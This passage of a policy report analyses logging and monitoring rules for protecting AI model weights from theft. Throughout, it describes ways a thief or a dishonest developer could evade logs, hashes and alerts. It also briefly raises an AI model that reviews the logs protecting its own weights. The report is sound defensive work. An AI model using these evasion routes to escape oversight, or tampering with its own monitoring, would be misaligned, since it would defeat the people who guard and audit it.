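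Recovering weights from a deployed model's answers is closer to what the log is for, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that keeping weights confidential also requires defences against such extraction. No single request would look like an attempt to recover them. A million answers of 4 kilobytes each come to 4 GB, or 0.2 per cent of the size of the weights, so anyone who wanted the whole model would probably need a huge number of requests. Recovering a small part might take far fewer. Each customer's total requests and volume of answers are therefore more informative than any one log entry.

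Requirement 10 of PCI DSS excludes cardholders' activity, so a shop need not keep an audit record when a customer looks at their own saved card. That customer learns nothing about anyone else's card, but an AI customer learns a little about a model that the developer wants to protect from everyone, and thousands of these small disclosures can together reveal much more. A rule for weights should therefore exempt customers' use of the model from the weight-access log but require a separate usage log with each customer's totals.

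In M-21-31, Young went much further and required agencies to log the full contents of web application requests and responses, which for an AI service could mean every conversation. Such a log would help investigators look for recovery or distillation, but it would also contain a lot of private information. Young told agencies to assess whether they were protecting the data properly. For a company with millions of customers, a better default would probably be to log usage totals and examine suspicious accounts more closely.

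### Releasing keys only to verified hardware

Encrypting weights can let the developer log when they are loaded into memory. This technique relies on trusted execution environments, which RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes as isolated parts of a computer that keep data encrypted in memory and decrypt it only when a computation needs it. They are meant to protect the data even if an intruder has taken over the operating system. Running software in these environments is called confidential computing.

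The weights become readable only at the end of a series of steps, which NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* sets out for its own hardware:

1. The developer encrypts the checkpoint and gives the key to a key-release service.
2. The company that operates the server starts an approved software image in a protected virtual machine.
3. The hardware produces signed evidence of what is running. This is called attestation.
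4. The key-release service compares the evidence with the developer's policy.
5. If they match, the service sends the key into the protected virtual machine, which decrypts the weights. The operator can run the model but cannot read it.

The key-release service can record each decision it makes. The record could include the same details as the attestation tokens in a confidential service from the AI company Cohere. Each token identifies the environment, the policy that the verifier applied and the time of the check, according to Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted*. The key-release service could add the model's name and the job number.

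On a normal day, the example's replicas would need 500 key releases, compared with 200,000 file reads. A thief could still copy all 400 encrypted files but could not use them without the key. A request for the key from an unapproved machine would fail, and the refusal would be recorded. A request from an approved machine might succeed, and the reviewer would then see a 501st release. An innocent restart could also cause an extra release, so the reviewer would still need the job number to help tell the two apart.

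This would improve the records for several other routes. A backup, a snapshot or a file on a server's local disk would stay encrypted, and anyone who wanted to use it would have to request the key, which would create a record. The same would apply to a partner's copy if the developer controlled the key-release service. The developer would have to require a new key release for every load, because a server that stored the key after its first request could restart from a local copy for months without creating another record.

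Neither main benchmark clearly requires a record of each release of a decryption key. PCI SSC includes key-management systems in the scope of its standard and tells companies to give as few people as possible access to keys. M-21-31's general cloud category required agencies to log changes to key management, which would cover a new key or a new policy but not clearly each use of an existing key. A rule for weights should explicitly require a record of every release, or refused release, of a key that can decrypt them.

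Lost performance is no longer a strong objection to using confidential computing when serving models. In 2024, RAND strongly recommended confidential computing for its two highest security levels, but only when the technology was available. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still repeats an older finding that confidential computing on accelerators did not support several chips working together. Asad and Grunseid have since tested it on a server with eight of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips and found that it reduced serving throughput by about 1 to 3 per cent in a well-configured system. The loss could be 30 to 40 per cent with standard software that lacked the right settings, and training on eight chips lost 10 to 13 per cent. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from a low figure, but they compared the same machine with the protection on and off.

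### What key-release records miss

A key-release record shows that a machine received access to the weights, but not what it did with them. A replica that ran for a month without restarting would produce only one record. What happens to the weights after the release depends on the approved software. RAND's recommendations for its higher levels included auditing and signing that software in advance to make sure it did not leak the weights. An employee who got a harmful change through the audit would receive the key in the normal way, and the record would look routine. The developer should therefore log who approves each version of the software and who changes the release policy.

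The approved software can also include the logging program. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discusses requiring every run of a model to go through access controls, safety filters and audit logging. If the key-release policy accepted only software containing the logger, a successful release would also be evidence that the logger was present at the start.

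Security tools on the host can't see inside a protected virtual machine, so the protection restricts defenders as well as intruders. Asad and Grunseid found that NVIDIA's performance-analysis tool deliberately turns off its accelerator tracing in protected mode so that it cannot leak memory contents. This reduces the risk from diagnostic files but also removes a source of information about unusual activity. The software inside the virtual machine has to produce its own records and send them out without including the weights or keys.

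Confidential computing also covers only part of a checkpoint's life. Pattern Labs and Anthropic limit their design to serving, leaving out training, research, backups and the links between accelerators. They warn that an insecure backup could defeat the whole arrangement. Asad and Grunseid measured encrypted links between the chips in one server but not transfers between servers, which they expect to be harder. Developers could address this by keeping the weights in protected environments from the start of training, so that even their own staff never handle them directly. That would be a major change for researchers who are used to opening checkpoints on their own machines.

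Physical attacks are a more basic weakness. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that designers of this hardware have generally favored low overhead over resistance to physical attack. *PAL*M* (2026), which proposes a way to attest to properties of large models, assumes that nobody tampers with the hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says that an attacker may be able to learn secrets by measuring a chip's power use or timing. Any of these methods may leave no key-release record.

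RAND, by contrast, specified that the trusted environment must protect against physical attack. A developer that uses ordinary confidential computing may therefore not meet RAND's standard for the higher levels. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked a tamper-resistant hardware module for weights eighth in importance, four places below confidential computing. Such a module could address the weakness to physical attack, but according to the paper, engineers still need to design and build it.

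The developer must also trust some components that it cannot inspect, because some of the hardware vendor's low-level code is closed. A flaw in that code could undermine the attestation, and the key-release service would then log a normal release to a machine that should not have received the key. Much of the software is open to outside audit, and Cohere's *Security Model* says customers need not trust Cohere or the cloud provider.

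Finally, encryption makes the key a target. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* cautions that a leak too slow to carry a whole model can still carry small secrets, and a typical encryption key is only 256 bits long. A thief who already had the encrypted files would need only the key to read them. The developer should therefore keep logging reads of encrypted checkpoints. If the log shows an unexplained copy, the developer can re-encrypt its files under a new key and destroy every copy of the old key. The stolen files will then remain unreadable, provided the thief has not already obtained the old key.

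## Protecting the records, reviewing them, and noticing when logging stops

If applied to model weights, the existing rules on protecting and reviewing logs would work well against an intruder or a dishonest employee. M-21-31 has the strongest protections against tampering, PCI DSS has the clearest rules on review, and both require an alert when logging fails. The rules would do much less to expose a developer that wants to hide its own access to the weights, because the developer runs the logging system, sets its clocks and receives its alerts.

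A developer might want to hide access, for example to conceal a theft from customers and regulators, or to conceal that staff had used a new model before finishing its safety tests. A dishonest developer only has to satisfy whoever reads the log from outside, while an intruder has to get past the developer's security team.

### Who can read, change or delete the log

Blumira, which sells security-monitoring software, lists unexpected log clearing and changes to log-management software among the signs of an attack. The federal and payment-card rules protect logs in similar ways, but M-26-14 places most of its protections at the higher maturity levels.

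| Protection | PCI DSS 10.3 | M-21-31 | M-26-14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on reading | People with a job-related need | The same; agencies also record and review who views the logs | Just-in-time access at Level 4 |
| Limits on altering | No individual may alter entries | Only people with a job-related need | None specific |
| Separate copy | Prompt backup to a central server or media that are hard to alter | Forwarding in near real time; prompt backup | Optional; the agency's main security team must be able to reach the logs |
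| Detecting changes | Alert if existing entries change | Hash checks for as long as the agency keeps the log | Regular hashing from Level 3 |
| Encryption | None in 10.3 | In transit; cryptographic protection against tampering | In storage from Level 2; also in transit from Level 3 |
| Disposal of old logs | None in 10.3 | None specific | Two-gate approval at Level 4 |

The separate copy is probably the most useful of these protections. If an intruder takes over a replica's server and erases its local log, any entries that have already reached a central server will survive. PCI SSC requires "prompt" backup but sets no time limit, so a company could argue that an hourly backup qualifies. The theft in the example takes 27 minutes, so the intruder could copy the whole checkpoint and erase the evidence between two backups. Young's requirement to forward logs in near real time is a better model,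 although it doesn't set an exact limit either.

A central copy is much less useful if the same account controls both the log and the weights. If one administrator manages the developer's entire cloud account, including the checkpoint store and the log server, anyone who stole that administrator's password could take the weights and then delete the log. PCI SSC and Young both suggest separating logs from other systems, but neither explicitly requires different people to administer the protected data and its access log. A rule for weights should include that requirement.

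PCI DSS is also stricter about editing. M-21-31 allowed people with a job-related need to modify log files, whereas PCI SSC's stated objective is that personnel cannot modify them at all. The PCI approach is better for logs of access to weights, because an engineer can correct a wrong entry by adding a new one and leaving the original in place.

M-26-14 has weaker requirements than M-21-31 and later deadlines. At Level 1, an agency only has to store its logs. The memo requires encryption in storage at Level 2 and hashing at Level 3, which agencies need not reach until July 2027. M-21-31 required hash checks in its first compliant tier, due in August 2022. Encryption is no substitute for hashing, because it stops outsiders from reading a log but does not stop someone with the right permissions from deleting it.

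The two measures at Level 4 are worth copying. Just-in-time access gives an analyst permission to read the logs only while a task requires it, so a stolen analyst account usually won't give access to them. Vought does not define "two-gate approvals" for retiring logs, but the phrase presumably means that disposal requires two separate approvals, which would prevent one insider from destroying the evidence alone. However, Level 4 has no deadline, so no agency has to adopt either measure.

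FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, is similarly cautious. Its *Monitoring, Logging, and Auditing* (2026) calls for centralised, tamper-resistant logging by cloud providers but makes just-in-time access to logs optional.

CISA's Logging Reference Architecture treats the logging system as a target. According to Help Net Security, CISA calls the system "a security-critical capability" whose compromise can hide attacks and corrupt evidence. CISA also warns agencies against letting their SIEM software hold the only lasting record of an event, because the software may process entries as they arrive and discard details. For example, it might condense 400 file reads into one "model loaded" entry, which would not show how many files a thief had taken.

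The developer should therefore keep the store's original entries unaltered and let the SIEM work on a copy. Young similarly required agencies to be able to replay the original log. Barmettler reports that CISA also wants agencies to preserve a record of where each entry came from and to set aside some logs as immutable evidence. Weight-access records would be an obvious candidate for the logs set aside.

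### How a hash chain exposes a changed record

The same data always produces the same hash, and even a tiny change to the data produces a different one. With a modern hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. A developer can therefore hash a finished log file, store the hash somewhere else, and hash the file again later to check whether it has changed.

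M-21-31 required agencies to make this comparison periodically and whenever someone opened the log. M-26-14 requires regular hashing at Level 3 but does not specify when to compare the results. PCI SSC does not specify a technique but requires software that raises an alert when existing entries change. The software should ignore new entries, since they are a normal part of logging.

If each record is hashed separately, someone could delete a record along with its hash, and every remaining record would still match its own hash. A hash chain solves this by including each record's hash in the calculation of the next record's hash. None of the three rules explicitly requires a chain.

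In the following example, an intruder uses an administrator's account to read file 213 and later edits record 2 to blame replica 138. The hashes are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Record | Data used to calculate the hash | Original hash | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "02:14, replica 137 read file 212" | 7b1e | 7b1e |
| 2 | "02:15, admin 6 read file 213", plus the hash of record 1 | c40a | 19f3 |
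| 3 | "02:16, replica 9 read file 1", plus the hash of record 2 | e852 | 5d67 |

The edit changes the hash of record 2, which changes the hash of record 3. If a separate system has kept the original final hash, e852, anyone who recalculates the chain will get 5d67 and know that someone has tampered with the log. Deleting record 2 would also change the final hash. The mismatch would not reveal the original wording, so the developer would still need the backup.

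A hash chain cannot reveal an event that the system never recorded. If the administrator's read had produced no entry, the log would go from record 1 to record 3, and the chain would still be valid. It would also be valid if the software had written a false entry.

The check also fails if an intruder controls both the log and the reference hash. After editing record 2, the intruder could recalculate the chain and replace e852 with 5d67 in the reference system, so the next check would find a match. This is another reason for different people to run the two systems.

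The developer must also send out the latest hash often enough. If it sends one only once an hour, an intruder who starts just after a hash goes out can finish the theft and rewrite the log before the next. Sending one every minute would limit the intruder to rewriting the records of about 15 file reads at a time. A typical hash is 32 bytes long, so this would take about 46 kilobytes a day, which is too little data to justify sending hashes less often.

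### What clock errors do to an investigation

Investigators usually have to combine several logs to reconstruct a theft, and they can put the events in order only if the clocks agree. M-21-31 had the most demanding clock rule. It required timestamps in milliseconds. Agencies were to use a GPS clock as their reference, NIST's authenticated time service if GPS was impossible, and public time servers only as a last resort.

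PCI DSS 10.6 focuses more on how the correct time reaches each system in a company. Designated time servers must get the time from accepted outside sources, and every other system must get it from those servers. The company must also limit who can change the time settings, and must log and review any change on a critical system, because attackers alter clocks to hide their activity. M-26-14 is looser. It requires agencies to keep accurate timestamps, synchronised to a traceable source of their choice, and encourages sources traceable to NIST or the US Naval Observatory.

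None of these rules sets a maximum error. A timestamp can have three decimal places and still be ten minutes wrong.

Suppose an investigator finds a suspicious command in a server's log and wants to match it to a read in the central store's log. The store records an average of 2.3 reads a second. If the two clocks may differ by up to ten seconds in either direction, about 46 reads could be the match. If they may differ by up to a minute, about 280 could be. The number could be much higher after a software update, when many replicas restart together.

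Clock errors can also reverse the apparent order of events. For example, an account might read its first file of model weights nine seconds after an engineer gives it permission. If the permission system's clock is 15 seconds fast, the logs will show the permission arriving after the read. An investigator might then waste hours looking for a bypass of the access controls that never happened.

Job numbers make clock accuracy less critical, because two entries with the same number belong together even if their times disagree. For weights, a maximum error of one second would probably be enough, because each file takes about four seconds to send. The rule should state that limit and require the developer to measure the error regularly. A GPS clock would be excessive for many developers, and a company that rents its storage cannot choose the clock behind the provider's timestamps. Such a company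 should at least find out how accurate that clock is.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Best practices for event logging and threat detection*, written with agencies from the United States and several other countries, recommends recording log times in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which has no time zones or daylight saving. It also recommends using more than one time source in case the main one fails. Physical access records need accurate times too, because a planned repair could look like an unexplained shutdown if a data centre's badge reader is an hour off.

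### Finding one theft among 200,000 reads

Under PCI DSS 10.4, a company must review the logs of every system that stores, processes or transmits card data at least once a day, including holidays. It must do the same for other critical systems and for security equipment such as firewalls. For everything else in scope, the company chooses the interval through a risk analysis. Since 31 March 2025, companies have had to use automated tools for these reviews, because people cannot realistically read so many entries. They must also follow up on anything suspicious.

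For model weights, this would mean a daily review of logs from the central store, all 500 servers and the system that releases decryption keys. That would be a sensible minimum, but the review could take place almost 24 hours after a 27-minute theft. It would then be too late to prevent that theft, though it might stop the thief from taking a second model.

To interrupt the copying, the developer needs an automated alert within minutes. In the example, the thief has 75 of the 400 files after five minutes, so an alert that blocked the account then would limit the theft to less than a fifth of the checkpoint. Young and Vought both require automated alerts but set no such time limit. According to Barmettler, however, CISA expects agencies to specify acceptable delays in their logging plans. A rule for weights should require a limit in minutes.

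M-26-14 grades agencies partly on how much of its baseline their alerts cover:

- **Level 1:** less than 50 per cent
- **Level 2:** 50 to 70 per cent
- **Level 3:** at least 70 per cent
- **Level 4:** at least 95 per cent

Vought does not explain how to calculate these shares. One of the baseline's eleven activities is generating alerts for the other ten. If those ten count equally, an agency could reach Level 3 with alerts for seven. It might then lack the three alerts that matter most for weights, which cover the identity behind an operation, the files accessed and the amount of data taken. The baseline requires appropriate alerts for all ten, whatever level an agency reaches. A rule for weights should name the alerts that every developer must have.

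PCI SSC advises companies to establish a baseline of normal activity and look for departures from it. For the serving system, the total number of reads is a poor baseline. Suppose ten of the 500 replicas crash on an average day and reload the weights, adding 4,000 reads. If crashes happen independently, their number will typically vary by about three from day to day, which changes the total by about 1,200 reads, three times as many as the theft involves.

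The developer can do better by checking each replica's account separately. On the day of the theft, an alert for any account with more than 400 reads would go off about ten times for crashes and once for the thief. If the developer also logs restarts, as the Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends, software can match the crashes to their reloads and dismiss those alerts, leaving only the one for the thief's load, which has no matching restart.

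| Departure from the routine | Can a reviewer detect it? | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 400 extra reads in the daily total | No, ordinary crashes hide them | A crash and reload |
| 800 reads by one replica's account | Yes, if replicas don't share an account | A second restart |
| A load without a restart | Yes, if restart records are reliable | A lost restart record |
| An unfamiliar account reading weights | Yes, from the first file | A new researcher |
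| Data sent to an unfamiliar address | Yes, if the log includes destinations | A newly installed server |
| Reads of a model that no replica serves | Yes | A research project or a backup |
| One extra read through each of 400 accounts | Only by matching every read to a job | Failed transfers that the software retried |
| A copy made from a replica's memory | Not from the store's log | None, because the store records nothing |

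Matching every read to a restart and an approved job is therefore more useful than looking for unusual totals. It also works on the day the developer releases a new model. If all 500 replicas load the new model in addition to their normal reload, the day's reads double to 400,000. A thief could then easily evade an alert based on volume, but each legitimate load would still match an approved job.

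Researchers' activity is much less regular, so software that learns each person's habits could be more useful for monitoring them. M-21-31's top tier required agencies to use such software to detect stolen credentials, misuse of privileged accounts, improper access and intruders moving between systems. Most agencies missed the deadline for that tier, so it is hard to judge how well the requirement worked.

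This kind of monitoring has limits. A dishonest researcher who normally loads a checkpoint every morning could load it as usual and then copy it from the research machine, and the store's log would show nothing unusual. If an intruder was already active while the software was learning the normal pattern, the software could treat the intruder's activity as normal. The Australian Cyber Security Centre also warns about intruders who "live off the land", using tools already installed on a system so that their activity looks harmless. For example, a thief might download weights with the same program that the replicas use.

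An AI developer would probably want its own models to help with the review. Help Net Security reports that CISA's architecture allows AI in this role, but treats its output as separate from the original records and keeps humans in charge of decisions with serious consequences. Barmettler adds that the AI must not alter evidence. These limits are especially sensible for a developer, because the model reviewing the log could be the one whose weights the log is supposed to protect. At a minimum, that model should not have permission to change the log or dismiss an alert about access to its own weights.

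### Noticing when logging stops

An intruder who switches off logging before copying the weights leaves no record of the copying for a reviewer to find. M-21-31 required agencies to set up and monitor "traps" that detect interruptions in the flow of log data. If logging stopped unexpectedly, the people responsible had to receive an alert in near real time and investigate promptly. From the second compliant tier onwards, both the bureau's own team and the agency's central security team had to monitor the traps. This shared monitoring is a good protection against insiders, because one employee could not quietly dismiss an alert.

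PCI DSS 10.7.2 requires companies to detect and promptly address failures of their logging systems, change-detection tools and log-review tools. Before 31 March 2025, the rule on such failures applied only to service providers and did not mention log-review tools. Including them closes an important gap, because a system can keep recording logs normally while nobody is checking them.

M-26-14 does not specifically require an alert when logging stops. CISA's architecture partly makes up for this, because one of its checklists, according to Help Net Security, covers whether an agency can tell when its logging has degraded.

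Silence is hard to interpret for weights. A replica that loads the model once a day may make no reads for more than 23 hours, so an alert after an hour without entries would go off constantly. The developer needs other ways to tell a quiet system from a broken one:

- Each server can send a short signal every minute to show that its logging program is running.
- The program can number its entries, so that a jump from 4,117 to 4,119 reveals a missing one.
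- A test account can read a harmless file every few minutes and check that an entry appears.

Some partial failures would show up only in the test read. Suppose an intruder changes the store's settings so that it still logs new files but not reads. The regular signals continue and the entry numbers have no gaps, but the thief's 400 reads go unrecorded. The test file should be in the same folder as the weights, because otherwise the intruder could turn off logging for the weights' folder without affecting the test. M-21-31 also required agencies to detect unauthorised changes to their logging settings, which would provide a second warning.

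Entries can also disappear without anyone turning off the log. The Australian Cyber Security Centre notes that many systems overwrite old entries when they run out of space. An intruder could exploit this by generating millions of harmless events. Forwarding entries immediately would protect them, and an alert for an unusually full or fast-growing log would also help.

After a failure, PCI DSS 10.7.3 requires the company to restore the system, document the cause and duration, and address any security problems that arose in the meantime. For weights, the developer should compare network traffic during the gap with the loads it had planned. If logging was down for 40 minutes and a server sent out 2 TB that can't be traced to any job, the developer should assume someone has taken the model.

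A stricter rule would block the store from sending weights while logging is down. Neither PCI DSS nor M-21-31 requires this, perhaps because a shop or a government office could not easily stop work whenever a log failed. An AI developer could continue answering customers, because its replicas already have the weights in memory. If the replicas' daily reloads were spread evenly, an hour without logging would postpone about 21 of them. The main risk is that a fault or an attacker could stop the developer from restarting its service after a large crash. The rule could allow an emergency override if two named people approved it and a separate system recorded the decision.

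### A developer that hides its own access

Most of these provisions assume that the organisation wants to know what happened. PCI SSC, for example, requires companies to protect logs against changes by "individuals" and to send failure alerts to their own staff. If a company's leadership wants to hide a copy of the model weights, it can order the same staff to change the log, ignore the alert and recalculate the hashes.

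| How a developer could hide a copy | Would the rules' protections expose it? | What would make it harder |
|---|---|---|
| Change or delete the entry later | No, if the developer also holds the reference hash | An outside party that holds the latest hash |
| Record the copy as an automatic restart | No | A separate record from a cloud provider |
| Leave an access route out of the log | No | Independent traffic measurements; unannounced test reads |
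| Turn off logging and report a fault | Only if someone outside learns of it | Failure alerts that also go to an outside party |
| Set the clocks back and write a new log | No | An outside party that notes when each hash arrives |

Sending the hashes outside the company would be the cheapest improvement. If a regulator or auditor received the latest hash every minute, the developer could not rewrite last month's log without creating a mismatch. The outside party would not need to see the log until it had a reason to check it. Each hash's arrival time would also show that the entries it covers existed by then, regardless of the developer's clocks. If the hashes stopped arriving, the outside party would know at once that something was wrong.

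But the hashes only protect against later changes to the log. A developer that planned ahead could keep an accurate log for itself and send out hashes of a false one. It could also record an unauthorised copy under a genuine-looking job number. To detect either, a reviewer needs evidence from a source other than the developer.

A cloud provider could supply some of that evidence. If the developer's log showed that the store had sent out 1,000 TB in a day but the provider had measured 1,002 TB, the difference would be the size of one checkpoint. A 0.2 per cent discrepancy might also be a measurement error, so figures for individual servers would be much more useful. If the developer's log showed 2 TB for one server and the provider had measured 4 TB, measurement error would be an unlikely explanation.

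This comparison depends on the provider being independent of the developer. Some AI developers own their data centres, and some cloud companies have invested heavily in the developers that rent from them. In those cases, a reviewer who doubted the log would need measurements from equipment that neither the developer nor the cloud company controlled.

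## How long records must be kept

Protecting logs from tampering doesn't help investigators if the owner deletes them on schedule before anyone suspects a theft. M-21-31 required federal agencies to keep most logs for 30 months, whereas PCI DSS and M-26-14 require only 12 months. OMB shortened the federal period mainly to save money, but records of access to model weights are small enough that a developer could keep them for 30 months at little cost.

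### The periods in each document

| Document | Ready to search | Total time kept | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-21-31 (withdrawn) | 12 months | 30 months | Google Cloud logs: 6 months ready, 24 in total; packet capture: 72 hours |
| M-26-14 baseline | 6 months | 12 months | Other federal records rules may require longer |
| PCI DSS 10.5.1 | Latest 3 months | 12 months | None |
| SP 800-92, low-impact systems | No example | 1 to 2 weeks | Examples only |
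| SP 800-92, moderate-impact systems | No example | 1 to 3 months | Examples only |
| SP 800-92, high-impact systems | No example | 3 to 12 months | Examples only |

M-21-31 lists 12 months of "active storage", which makes data easy to use often, and 18 months of "cold data storage", which keeps costs down but still allows some access. The second period is most naturally read as following the first, for a total of 30 months. But the memorandum does not add the two figures, and an agency could have argued that it only had to keep logs for 18 months.

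In M-26-14, the six-month "searchable" period and the 12-month "retrievable" period both start when a log is created, so an agency may delete the log after 12 months, not 18. Analysts can use searchable data immediately, while retrievable data may first need preparation, such as moving it out of an archive. PCI DSS is looser, because logs that a company can restore quickly from backups count as "immediately available".

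SP 800-92 bases its example periods on how much harm a security failure in the system could do. NIST warns organisations not to adopt the examples as they stand. A store of frontier model weights would presumably count as high-impact, but a developer could still keep records for just three months and be within the example range. In the draft revision, Scarfone and Souppaya ask reviewers whether to add advice on storage costs.

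### Two mistakes to avoid

The tiers in M-21-31 determined which logs an agency had to keep, and the usual 12 and 18 months applied at every criticality level. An agency at EL1 therefore had to keep its records of access to files in cloud storage for as long as an agency at EL3. Some summaries suggest shorter periods for lower tiers, such as PolicyRisk's 30 days for EL1 and 90 days for EL2, but Young's table contains no such periods. PolicyRisk also describes archived logs as retrievable within 24 hours, but Young set no deadline for restoring them.

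Young's table seems to give no retention period for events across a container cluster, because the column that should state it repeats the name of the category. This is probably a drafting error, but it affects the logs most likely to show that an intruder had started an extra container on a server holding weights.

M-26-14 is confusing for a different reason. Its baseline requires six searchable months, but its maturity levels demand less until Level 4:

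| Maturity level | Searchable | Retrievable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No minimum | 6 months |
| 2 | No minimum | 12 months |
| 3 | 3 months | 12 months |
| 4 | 6 months | 12 months |

An agency could reach Level 3 on time with only three months of searchable logs and still fall short of the six-month baseline. M-26-14 does not explain the difference. The most plausible reading is that the baseline is the requirement and the levels measure progress towards it, so anyone who borrows from the memo should use six months. A rule for weights should avoid this ambiguity by giving a single set of periods.

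### A theft discovered after 14 months

Suppose a thief copies the 400 files that make up the developer's checkpoint on 3 December 2026. On 3 February 2028, a researcher finds the model running on a server that has no connection to the developer. The developer wants to know which account read the files and where it sent them.

| Rule the developer followed | Earliest permitted deletion | What remains on 3 February 2028 |
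|---|---|---|
| SP 800-92, high-impact example | 3 March to 3 December 2027 | Nothing |
| PCI DSS | 3 December 2027 | Nothing |
| M-26-14 baseline | 3 December 2027 | Nothing |
| M-21-31, Google Cloud | 3 December 2028 | The record, in cold storage |
| M-21-31, other logs | 3 June 2029 | The record, in cold storage |

All of these periods are minimums, and a cautious developer might have kept its logs longer. But a developer that kept them only as long as PCI DSS or M-26-14 required would have deleted the evidence two months before needing it. It would still have its current list of permissions, but that list might be very different from the one in 2026.

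Investigators also need records from before the theft to learn how the thief got in. If the intruder had entered the network on 3 August 2026, four months before copying anything, the earliest useful entries would be 18 months old when the investigation began. A 30-month rule would preserve them for another year, but if the developer had read M-21-31 as requiring only 18 months in total, it could delete them on the day the investigation began.

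Logs can also be lost when a theft is discovered before they expire. If a developer keeps logs for 12 months and discovers a theft 11 months after it happened, the entries recording it will be due for deletion a month later, and an automatic process may delete them if nobody stops it. None of the three minimum periods is extended when an investigation starts. NIST SP 800-92 comes closest to addressing this by advising organisations to decide how they will mark, store and protect logs after a request to preserve them. A rule for weights should require the developer, as soon as it suspects a theft, to stop deleting records of file reads and the job records and sign-in logs needed to interpret them.

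### How long intruders go unnoticed

Fourteen months would be an unusually long time for an ordinary break-in to go undetected. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), based on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025, reports a median "dwell time" of 14 days. Dwell time is the number of days an intruder is present before being detected. The median has fallen from 146 days in 2015, according to Fixed Intel, but it has risen slightly since 2023, when it was 10 days.

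Espionage takes much longer to detect. *Adversary Tactics Diverge as Dwell Time Hits 14 Days, Mandiant Report Warns* gives a dwell time of 122 days for a group of cases that combines cyber espionage with North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false identities. Model weights could plausibly be stolen either way. Mandiant also reports that some attackers stay hidden longer by settling in edge devices, such as the equipment that connects a company's network to the internet, because these devices often lack standard monitoring.

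The next table applies the rules to several delays between a theft and its discovery, assuming that the organisation does only what the rules require. The nine-month and 14-month delays are illustrations, not averages.

| Delay before discovery | M-21-31 | PCI DSS | M-26-14 baseline | M-26-14 at Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Ready | Ready | Ready | Ready |
| 122 days | Ready | May need restoring | Ready | May need restoring |
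| 9 months | Ready, except Google Cloud | May need restoring | May need restoring | May need restoring |
| 14 months | May need restoring | Deleted | Deleted | Deleted |

These figures partly support OMB's choice of 12 months. Even in an espionage case of median length, investigators would have about eight months of records from before it began. The three months of searchable records at Level 3 look less adequate, because half of such cases would last at least a month longer than that.

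But a median gives little information about the slowest cases, which are the reason for keeping records longer. Mandiant can count only intrusions that somebody eventually found. Its overall figure also includes attacks meant to have an immediate effect, such as encrypting a company's files for ransom, which victims usually discover quickly. A thief who copies weights has good reason to avoid notice, and the developer's own copy still works normally afterwards.

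Dwell time also ends when someone detects the intruder, even if nobody yet knows what the intruder took. A developer might remove malware from a server after two weeks, conclude that the incident was minor, and learn a year later that someone had copied its model. Fixed Intel reports that 34 per cent of victims learned of the intrusion from an outside party. If the intruder stole weights, an outside party might have nothing to report until someone used or published the model.

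### Testing OMB's cost argument

Vought justifies retreating from M-21-31 by saying that some of its requirements proved "neither operationally feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies". His example is keeping vast quantities of data "without clear utility". His memorandum gives no figures for the cost or for how often agencies used their older logs.

Storage costs were not among the three main difficulties that agencies described to the Government Accountability Office in 2023, though they may have caused some of the technical problems that agencies reported. According to Federal News Network, the office also warned that the government's ability to detect and investigate attacks would be limited until agencies met all the logging requirements.

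For the developer in the example, the cost depends almost entirely on what each log contains. Suppose a log entry takes 1 kilobyte (KB) and storage costs 2 cents per gigabyte per month. Searchable storage may cost several times as much.

| What the developer keeps | Added per day | Kept for | Total stored | Monthly cost once full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One entry per file read | 0.2 GB | 30 months | 183 GB | About $4 |
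| One entry per 8 MB request | 125 GB | 30 months | 114 TB | About $2,300 |
| The text of customers' answers | 400 GB | 30 months | 365 TB | About $7,300 |
| Packet capture of every load | 1,000 TB | 72 hours | 3,000 TB | About $60,000 |

The replicas make 200,000 reads a day, so 30 months of the file-read log takes up less than a tenth of the space of a single checkpoint. Cutting the period to 12 months would save about $2 a month and lose the evidence in the 14-month case. OMB's objection doesn't apply to this log, since the data is clearly useful and there is little of it.

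In the second row, the software fetches each 5 GB file in 8 MB pieces, which makes 625 requests per file and 125 million requests a day. The resulting 114 TB of records is no longer trivial, but it is still modest next to the 4,300 TB of checkpoints the company generated during training. The developer could reduce the total by keeping every request for six months, which takes about 23 TB, and after that only one entry per file with the number of bytes sent. Those entries would still need to show failed and partial reads, because a thief might collect a file in fragments.

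OMB's argument is much stronger for the text of answers sent to customers. M-21-31 required agencies to keep the contents of web responses for the full period. If the developer answered 100 million requests a day at 4 KB each, the answers would take up about 2,000 times as much space as the file-read log and would rarely help anyone investigate the theft of a weight file.

Packet capture, a complete copy of the data crossing a network, is the least suitable of all. M-21-31 limited retention to 72 hours, but storing the daily loads for that long would still require 3 petabytes (3,000 TB). It also called for decrypted contents, so the capture system would hold 1,500 more copies of the model, and a thief could steal the weights from there. A weights rule should exclude the contents of these transfers and require only a record of which machines exchanged data, when and how much.

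An investigator needs more evidence than the file-read log, so the full cost would be higher than $4 a month. If each of the 500 servers also wrote 1 GB of system logs a day, 30 months of those logs would occupy about 457 TB and cost about $9,100 a month to store. Many of the entries would record routine events such as memory use. NIST's SP 800-92 sensibly advises requiring only the most important data and making the rest optional. The developer should keep file reads, key releases, job approvals, sign-ins and records of network transfers for 30 months, but could delete routine performance data much sooner.

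### Searchable, retrievable and immutable storage

CISA's Logging Reference Architecture adds a category that the retention rules lack, immutable data, which nobody can alter during a set period. It distinguishes this from searchable and retrievable data, and Help Net Security reports that CISA considers the distinction one of the architecture's most important storage decisions. Fast storage is expensive, so CISA wants agencies to choose which logs need it, which can move to cheaper storage and which to set aside as immutable evidence.

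The developer's file-read log is small enough to remain searchable for all 30 months. An analyst who learned of the theft in February 2028 could look up the 400 reads immediately. The larger log of individual requests could move to cheaper storage after six months. Retrieving all 114 TB at 10 gigabits per second would take about 25 hours, but retrieving one day's entries would take less than two minutes if the developer had arranged the archive by date.

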